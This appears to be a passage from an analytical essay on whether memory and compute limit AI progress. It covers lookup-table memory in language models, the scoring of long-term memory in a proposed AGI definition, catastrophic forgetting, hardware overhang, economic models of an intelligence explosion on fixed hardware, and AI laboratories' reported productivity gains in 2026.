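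Their addition, called Engram, takes the last two and the last three tokens at each point in the text. A fixed formula turns each group into row numbers in a very large table, and the model reads a learned list of numbers from each row. It multiplies these numbers by a gate between 0 and 1, which depends on how well they fit the wider context, and adds the result to its own calculation. The model can therefore retrieve a stored description of "Princess of Wales" in one step, and the gate can suppress it in a sentence about a pub of that name.

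Three of their models let us compare arranging the same weights better with adding storage. The first is a plain mixture of experts. The second has the same total number of weights, but it has fewer experts and keeps 5.7 billion of its weights in a table. The third differs from the second only in having a bigger table. All three were trained on the same text and use the same number of ordinary weights per token.

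| | Plain model | With table | With larger table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 26.7 billion | 26.7 billion | 39.5 billion |
| Weights in the table | none | 5.7 billion | 18.5 billion |
| Hard reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| Academic questions (MMLU) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| Little-known facts (PopQA) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
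| Short programs (HumanEval) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

Adding the table without adding weights raised scores on all 27 tests that Cheng and colleagues report, by an average of 2.6 points. Scores for rare facts hardly improved, while those for reasoning puzzles rose by five points. This may be because the table left more layers free for the harder part of the work. An analysis of internal activations found that the model's fifth layer had got about as far as the plain model's twelfth. Moving to a larger table increased the number of weights by almost half, but it raised the average by only 1.1 points and lowered scores on four tests. So the new arrangement helped more than the extra storage did. Cheng and colleagues think the larger table would have helped more with longer training, since its advantage was still growing when training stopped.

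They also varied the share of a fixed budget of spare weights that went to the table. The best share was 20 to 25%. At about 60%, the model did no better than one without a table, and beyond that it did worse. They write that "memory cannot replace computation" when the table's share is that large, much as one would expect from Block's machine.

The table is easier to keep in slower memory than other weights are, because its row numbers depend only on the text. The machine can identify the rows it needs before it starts calculating, and fetch them early. Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion weights in a server's ordinary memory, which slowed the model by less than 3%. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes that several servers share such a table. If this works for the largest models, developers can expand part of a model's long-term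 storage without buying more high-bandwidth memory, which is now scarce.

Later work has had mixed results. *FactorEngram* (2026) improves on both a plain transformer and the original design, but only in models with up to a billion weights. In one experiment in *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026), a table that looked up single tokens instead of groups made training worse. The least favourable result comes from *Think Twice* (2026), a report on two models called Logos and Praxis. Both had such a table but made almost no use of it after training, when the gate never rose above about 0.014. An earlier part of these models already combined neighbouring tokens, so the table added little. The developers could remove it with almost no loss, which made Logos 3.5 gigabytes smaller. They plan to try again with a table of 50 billion weights for rare facts, which would take up less than 12 gigabytes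 at 1.85 bits per weight.

### A zero for long-term storage

*A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, compares AI with a well-educated adult on ten abilities, each worth 10 points. Long-term storage is one of them, so it makes up a tenth of the general intelligence score.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
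| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 4 points for working memory. Both models got full marks with text, but GPT-5 lost points on sounds, images, videos and navigating a space. A longer context window would help only with the longest videos, so the score does not mean that GPT-5's window is too short. On retrieval, both models produced ideas quickly but lost all 4 points for accuracy because they often made up facts.

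The storage tests measure whether a system keeps what it learned in an earlier session. It might have to retell the plot of a film it saw last weekend, repeat an address mentioned that morning, or lay out a balance sheet in a format agreed earlier in the week. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on all of these tests, although the total score doubled in the more than two years between them. In August 2026 the project's website still listed scores for only these two models, so the zero may not hold for their successors.

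Hendrycks and colleagues describe long context windows and searchable databases as "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to hide a weakness. They argue that a long window is an inefficient substitute for storage and fails when a task takes days or weeks. The second claim is less clear for text that arrives at a human pace. An office worker who reads, hears and writes 20,000 words a day handles about six million tokens in a working year. Llama 3.1 70B would need a two-terabyte cache to hold them, which is the memory of seven Rubin GPUs. Compression like DeepSeek's could cut that to 40 gigabytes, which would fit on one. But an AI agent produces text much faster. At 50 tokens a second, it would fill a million-token window in under six hours. Even with enough memory, a model would still have to find the right item among millions of tokens and ignore the outdated ones.

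Adding up the points implies that strength in one ability can make up for a zero in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system with no long-term memory is not general, however good its mathematics. He replaces the ordinary average with

*G<sub>p</sub>* = [(*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>10</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) / 10]<sup>1/*p*</sup>

where each *s* is the score for one ability. This is the production function from earlier with ten equally weighted inputs instead of two, and *p* plays the part of ρ. At *p* = 1 the abilities are perfect substitutes for one another, and the formula gives the ordinary average. At *p* = −1 the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and one very low score drags down the whole result. Fourati averages over all values between −1 and 1. GPT-5 then drops from 58%, by his count, to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%.

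These results depend heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. The formula breaks down if any score is zero, so he replaces zeros with a very small number, apparently a millionth of full marks. At *p* = 0, the middle of his range, GPT-5 scores 16%. Replacing its zero with 1% instead would raise that to about 39%, although no test could reliably measure the difference between 0 and 1%. Fourati also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, where it scored between 10 and 18%. This is weak support, since percentages on unrelated tests are not on the same scale.

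Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. He argues that a slow system can still learn, while one that keeps nothing is "missing something constitutive". But his illustrative weights, which draw on research about human intelligence, give storage only 7% and put more on reasoning and mathematics, where GPT-5 does well. These weights would raise its total from 57% to 64%. His other proposal deals with the problem better. He would retest a system after a delay, without its earlier context, and report separately how much it kept.

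The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. How much a zero matters also depends on the task. Henry Molaison did well on intelligence tests without forming new memories. A model that can't form them can still answer a medical question or prove a theorem, but it could not take over a project that depends on what colleagues told it months earlier.

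Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, expect ordinary engineering to close most of the other gaps but think storage needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. Khoja, who helped write the definition, estimated a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

### Why cheap disks have not solved the problem

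A person who reads and hears 20,000 words a day takes in about 3.5 gigabytes of text over 80 years, which fits on a cheap memory card. A computer can easily record everything that happens to it, but turning that record into knowledge and skill is difficult.

Changing a model's weights tends to damage what they already hold, because each weight contributes to many answers and an adjustment that corrects one can spoil others. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in 1989 with a small network that learned to add one to other numbers. When they then taught it to add two, it quickly stopped getting the sums with one right. Language models have the same problem. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta taught a model new facts, then tested it on general-knowledge questions it could already answer before the training. Ordinary training reduced its score by 89%. Training a LoRA adapter, a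 small set of added weights that leaves the original ones unchanged, reduced it by 71%. When they used a lookup table and changed only the entries most specific to the new facts, the score fell by 11%.

A developer can also prevent forgetting by mixing old training text with the new, or by retraining the whole model. More hardware would make it easier to do this often. But a 100-megawatt data centre of current GPUs would need almost three days at peak speed to retrain the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights, so no company could afford to do this every evening for each of its customers.

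The system also has to choose what to keep. If a manager says "leave out the appendix", she may mean this report or every report from now on. Some of what people tell an assistant is wrong, private or true only for a few days. During training, developers select the text and reward good answers, but in an office often nobody says whether an answer was right, so a system that learned from everything it did would also learn its own mistakes.

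Recall is hard even when the information is stored. Suppose an assistant has to book dinner for a user and her friend Maria, and the user once mentioned in a message about a birthday cake that Maria is allergic to nuts. A search for earlier messages about restaurants will miss that message. Knowledge in a model's weights can be just as hard to reach. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33%.

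An external store can hold methods as well as facts. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that retrieves earlier examples of reasoning when given a new problem. Retrieval improved results in mathematics and programming even for a model that had probably trained on similar examples, but it did not consistently do better than letting that model reason for longer. Retrieval seems most useful for methods that a model has not already learned.

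Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an adapter that keeps changing as the system gains experience. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a capacity of at least two bits per weight for an adapter attached to a model with 1.5 billion weights. At that rate, an adapter with 10 million weights, stored in a 20-megabyte file, could hold 20 million bits, enough for about 400,000 of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies without the names. But learning was slow. A person can remember an address after hearing it once or twice, whereas several smaller models trained on the largest sets of random strings had not stored a single string, by the study's measure, after 16,000 rounds of adjustment.

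In January 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reported a training method that causes less forgetting. The model answers a question with a worked example in its prompt, and training adjusts the weights so that it gives similar answers without the example. Because the model learns from text it wrote, the weights don't have to change as much. One model learned several skills in succession this way and kept the earlier ones. The method takes more compute than ordinary training because the model has to write answers first, and someone still has to supply good examples.

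## Whether more hardware would carry a near-human system further

Suppose a company has an AI that does most intellectual work nearly as well as a capable professional, and the company doubles its hardware. The company can then run twice as many copies of the AI, run each copy faster, train a larger model, or do more experiments to find better methods.

Running more copies of the system raises their total output without making any one copy more able. The copies have the same weights, so they tend to fail at the same things. Running them faster doesn't add abilities either, although each copy can find better answers before a deadline if it can recognise a good one. A larger model can be more able individually, but the company has to train it first. Using the hardware for experiments doesn't improve the existing AI, but a successor can use whatever methods the experiments uncover.

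Running more AI systems could still change the world, even if no single system became more capable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the total intellectual work AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. It argues that once the two are comparable, AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

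*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates a limit on what numbers can do. Suppose AI can do a share α of research tasks, people have to do the rest, and extra work on one task cannot easily make up for a lack of work on another. With *L* human researchers and an unlimited supply of AI, research capacity cannot exceed

*L* / (1 − α)<sup>1/(1 − σ)</sup>

where σ, here below 1, is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At σ = 0.5, an AI that can do half the tasks can at most quadruple a laboratory's capacity. One that can do 90% of them can multiply it by up to 100, and one that can do 99% by up to 10,000. A company close to its limit would gain little from more machines until its AI learned to do more kinds of work.

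### Hardware that waits for software

Moravec, Vinge and others argued that computers as powerful as a brain will become cheap within decades, that somebody will probably write the software within another twenty years, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. Critics usually doubt that the software would follow so soon. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) points out that if the critics are right, the eventual change could be more sudden.

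Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, argues that if hardware is the limit, developers will build a human-level AI as soon as the largest computer they can afford is able to run it. They will have little computing power left for further copies, so later growth has to wait for new machines. If software is the limit, hardware will keep improving while researchers look for the right program. When they find it, they will have spare computing power, called a hardware overhang, and can immediately run many copies, or a faster or bigger version. If computing power doubles every two years, a program found twenty years after hardware could first run it could start with about a thousand copies.

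Sandberg suspected that software was the limit. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not improved as radically. He thought progress depended on rare insights and on experiments that researchers have to do one after another, so that 10,000 people working for one year probably could not match 1,000 people working for ten.

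An overhang would make hardware very effective just after a long period in which it had not been the main limit. But in his argument, Sandberg treats an AI's "effective intelligence" as proportional to its hardware, whether the hardware makes it faster, more able or more numerous. An overhang guarantees only greater numbers, and a thousand average researchers are not equivalent to one of extraordinary ability.

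Modern methods also weaken the case for a gradual start, because training a model takes so much more computation than running it. Meta used 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, which needs about 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> to produce a token. If training took three months, the same processors working at the same rate could then produce six million tokens a second, enough for 120,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second each. The number would be considerably lower in practice because processors spend time waiting for data from memory, and a system that thought for longer about each answer would produce fewer answers with the same number of tokens. Even so, a developer that had used all its hardware to train a human-level AI could probably run thousands of copies on the day it finished.

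### The climb past human level

In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Brian Tomasik expected hardware to slow AI's progress beyond human level. He imagined an arms race that increased spending on AI hardware by a factor of 10 to 50. A 50-fold increase would turn one human-level AI into 50, which he did not think obviously important. An AI that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person might do the work of 10,000 engineers, but he expected that more people than that would already be developing AI. Large projects also get less from each additional worker, and some tasks cannot be divided at all.

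He still considered speed and copying perhaps the strongest arguments for a rapid change. Following Hanson, he added that they might raise output once without speeding up its later growth. He also acknowledged that progress could be faster if hardware became many orders of magnitude more efficient.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives more weight to the program. Human brains have about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, but in a remark that Tomasik quotes, Yudkowsky attributes the difference between the two species mostly to "brain-level cognitive algorithms". He also argues that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the range of possible brain designs. If so, a small change to an AI's program might make an ordinary mind exceptional on the same hardware.

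The comparison with chimpanzees is weak evidence for this, because the neuron counts described earlier suggest that evolution mostly enlarged a standard primate brain. The comparison between people is stronger, because Einstein did not have several times as many neurons as his neighbours, so the number of neurons cannot explain what he achieved. That does not mean a programmer could easily find the equivalent change for an AI. Tomasik replied that great achievements also depend on other people and on tools. One Einstein with a million ordinary assistants would advance AI much faster than Einstein alone, and simple programs already give people some of that help.

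### Acceleration on fixed hardware

The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. Researchers now ask a narrower question, whether AI that improves AI software could keep accelerating if nobody added any hardware. Hardware would be the main limit above the human level if the AI slowed down until new chips arrived, but not if it kept accelerating without them.

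Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the growth of algorithmic efficiency, *A*, with the equation

d*A*/d*t* = θ *A*<sup>φ</sup> *F*(*K*, *L*)<sup>λ</sup>

*K* is the compute available for experiments and *L* is the amount of intellectual work by people or AI. *F* combines them with the substitution formula used earlier for hardware and software, and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain in efficiency is harder to find than the last. The exponent λ is at most 1, and lower when researchers working at the same time hinder one another.

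Suppose AI can do everything a human researcher does. Better algorithms make the AI cheaper to run, so the same chips can run more AI researchers, and *L* eventually grows in proportion to *A*. If intellectual work can easily replace experiments, meaning that σ is above 1, progress accelerates when

φ + λ > 1

With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.7, each doubling of efficiency makes the growth rate 15% higher. If λ is 0.3 instead, each doubling makes it 13% lower, so growth gradually slows.

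If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps *F*, however many AI researchers there are. Progress can then keep accelerating only if φ is above 1, which would mean that discoveries make further discoveries so much easier that even a constant number of human researchers would produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, so the dispute is largely about σ.

More hardware can speed up research without making it accelerate. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) compares AI self-improvement to an epidemic and uses a number, *R*, to measure how much of an improvement each development cycle passes on to the next. When *R* is below 1, the effect of an improvement dies away. Extra compute makes the cycles more productive but, in his simplest model, does not change *R*. When *R* is above 1, an advantage can multiply by at most *R* per cycle,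 however much research a laboratory does. For example, if each new model took six months to develop and *R* were 1.5, an initial advantage could grow at most 2.25-fold in a year.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that arguments for an intelligence explosion assume growth that nobody has justified. Chalmers's example assumes that its 10% gains continue for many generations. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad argues that they will probably shrink, because good ideas become harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and growth eventually reaches physical limits.

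Chips are his best example. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The industry has to keep adding researchers just to maintain its growth rate, so it does not seem to be heading for explosive growth.

But an 18-fold increase in research effort is about four doublings, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same period, or about five times for each doubling of effort. If the chips had been doing the research, so that effort doubled whenever chip density did, progress would have accelerated despite the growing difficulty. Diminishing returns prevent an intelligence explosion only if they are stronger than this kind of feedback. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*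 (2025), argue that for AI software the feedback may well be stronger.

The evidence on AI software is less favourable than that on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a return of about one, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources devoted to research have both roughly tripled each year. That is borderline for an explosion, even before considering how well AI can replace the people and experiments that produced the gains. Thorstad is right that supporters of the explosion hypothesis need to measure these returns, though he has not shown that an explosion is impossible.

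He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has usually brought only linear improvements in performance, as in chess. Whether the improvement is linear depends on how performance is measured. If every doubling of speed adds 80 Elo points, a program's rating rises linearly, but the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's is multiplied by about 1.6 each time. The feedback depends on how much a better AI speeds up research. Cunningham and colleagues note that the strength of this feedback is the same whichever scale is used for the AI's ability.

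### The compute that research needs

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If firms respond to such a change by shifting strongly towards compute, then compute and researchers are easy to substitute for each other. Their estimate was 2.58, which means that a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with about 2.6% more research compute per employee.

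They then measured experiments differently. A test on a tiny model may reveal little about a very large one, so researchers may need a certain number of experiments near the size of the best current models. The cost of such experiments has risen faster than wages. With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

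The data do not show which of these results is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute at most firms, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments a firm can run, so that input never varies in the second estimate. The ratio is also in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, although the two sources may define research differently.

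In an online discussion of the work, Whitfill accepted that σ might fall over time. Progress would then accelerate for a while but taper off once σ fell below 1.

Davidson had already answered Epoch AI's earlier version of the bottleneck objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch AI had pointed to American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines is about 0.7. The table shows how much faster than today AI software could improve if intellectual work were unlimited and compute stayed at its present level, assuming the formula gives both inputs equal weight.

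| Elasticity σ | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 1 | no limit |

Davidson finds a maximum speed-up below 10 times implausible, because an unlimited number of superhuman researchers could design better experiments, run them on smaller models, stop the unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee, and the median answer was six times. If that is right, a maximum of six would mean that ability beyond the best human level added no further speed-up.

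He also objects to extending the manufacturing figures so far. They come from cases where the ratio of workers to machines changed about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also describe the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. A reply to *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* on the Alignment Forum gives the example of AI companies that have their present staff but no computer except a man with an abacus. By the same formula, giving them modern GPUs would make progress only about four times as fast. This implausible result is a good reason to distrust a single elasticity over such a range, but it does not show that compute is plentiful now.

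Davidson's most important argument is that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. If a model of a given ability takes half as much compute to train, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. A sceptic can answer that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best models, and that these experiments grow as the models do. Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips over the past decade, so the world can run fewer such experiments, but that this has not slowed algorithmic progress.

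That history is less reassuring than it seems, because training runs grew enormously over the same decade and most of the measured efficiency gains appear only at large scale. A related key question, which Josephson raises in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, is whether important improvements found in small models carry over to large ones.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which ability equals training compute times the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. Better algorithms would then help only until their quality matched the available compute. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected ever larger machines. If the supply of chips were fixed, people or AI would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small training runs, as university researchers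 already do.

Davidson concludes that limited compute would probably not stop an intelligence explosion early on but could well stop it later. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that software improvements alone could raise effective training compute (actual compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

### What past innovations needed

A direct way to study the problem is to look up how much compute researchers used for past discoveries. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, did this for 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations on a single machine with eight GPUs. Eight H100s running at peak speed could perform that many in less than an hour and a half.

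Researchers who never had more than eight H100s could have developed about half of the innovations. About half would also have been possible with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation in total, because they only rearranged the arithmetic to give the same answer more efficiently. Some of these still required many chips at once. For example, ZeRO, a technique that spreads a model's training over many processors, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

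Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, the typical one in 2028 will use 10<sup>24</sup> operations and about 1,000 H100s. Researchers may be using larger machines simply because they have them, but discoveries that need little compute may also be running out.

Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, which leaves out failed attempts, which may have used far more compute, and many of the later tests that showed an idea still worked in a large model. Counting innovations equally also hides how much they differ in value. The two that mattered most in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis were the transformer, which needed very little compute to discover, and the 2022 rule for balancing model size and training text, which Hoffmann's team found by training more than 400 models.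 A laboratory with fixed hardware could therefore still make major discoveries, but it would probably miss some that depend on scale.

### What laboratories reported in 2026

By 2026, AI was doing a substantial part of the work at the companies that make it, though the evidence comes mostly from the companies themselves. Cunningham and colleagues collect the figures. Anthropic's researchers estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, in a survey the company published in April with its Claude Mythos Preview model. Anthropic also reported that its engineers were adding about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But lines of code are a poor measure of research, and people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them. Technical workers surveyed by the evaluation group METR put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times.

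Anthropic also compared its models with its researchers at deciding what to do next in an AI project. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. This skill is closer to what an intelligence explosion would need, though Anthropic was again judging its own product.

OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to its own coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1% or less. AI systems that do research now use some of the same chips that experiments need, so a laboratory with fixed hardware has to choose between giving those systems more time to think and running more experiments.

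Spending more on computation does not always keep improving an AI system's results. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% improvement. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but made almost no further progress after a few thousand dollars of computation. The agents' result comes from a single run on one task, though it resembles the diminishing returns from repeated tries described earlier.

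The world's stock of AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, but that growth depends on power, money and permission to build. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

Cunningham and colleagues used such figures to estimate whether AI progress was already sustaining its own acceleration. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. On past data, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. Assuming a return to research of one, acceleration would sustain itself if those seven points also tripled research productivity, an increase of about 15% per point.

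Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's researchers believe, each point added about

ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

or roughly 9%. At that rate, tripling efficiency would make research about 1.9 times as productive instead of three times. Progress would be faster than without AI, but it would not keep accelerating on fixed hardware.

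This result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho now guesses, and research inputs still only triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the estimated 9%. But research inputs have probably grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. METR's upper figure, a twofold gain in productivity, implies that each point adds only about 4%, which is below the threshold in either case. An average since early 2025 could also understate the current benefit per point, which Cunningham and colleagues think is rising.

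An acceleration could also stay narrow. AI might become very good at making training cheaper, a task where a program can check each result, without becoming much better at learning an unfamiliar job or judging which scientific question matters. Those abilities may depend on data that nobody has collected. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near future, although a system searching for cheaper training methods might also discover how to learn from much less experience.
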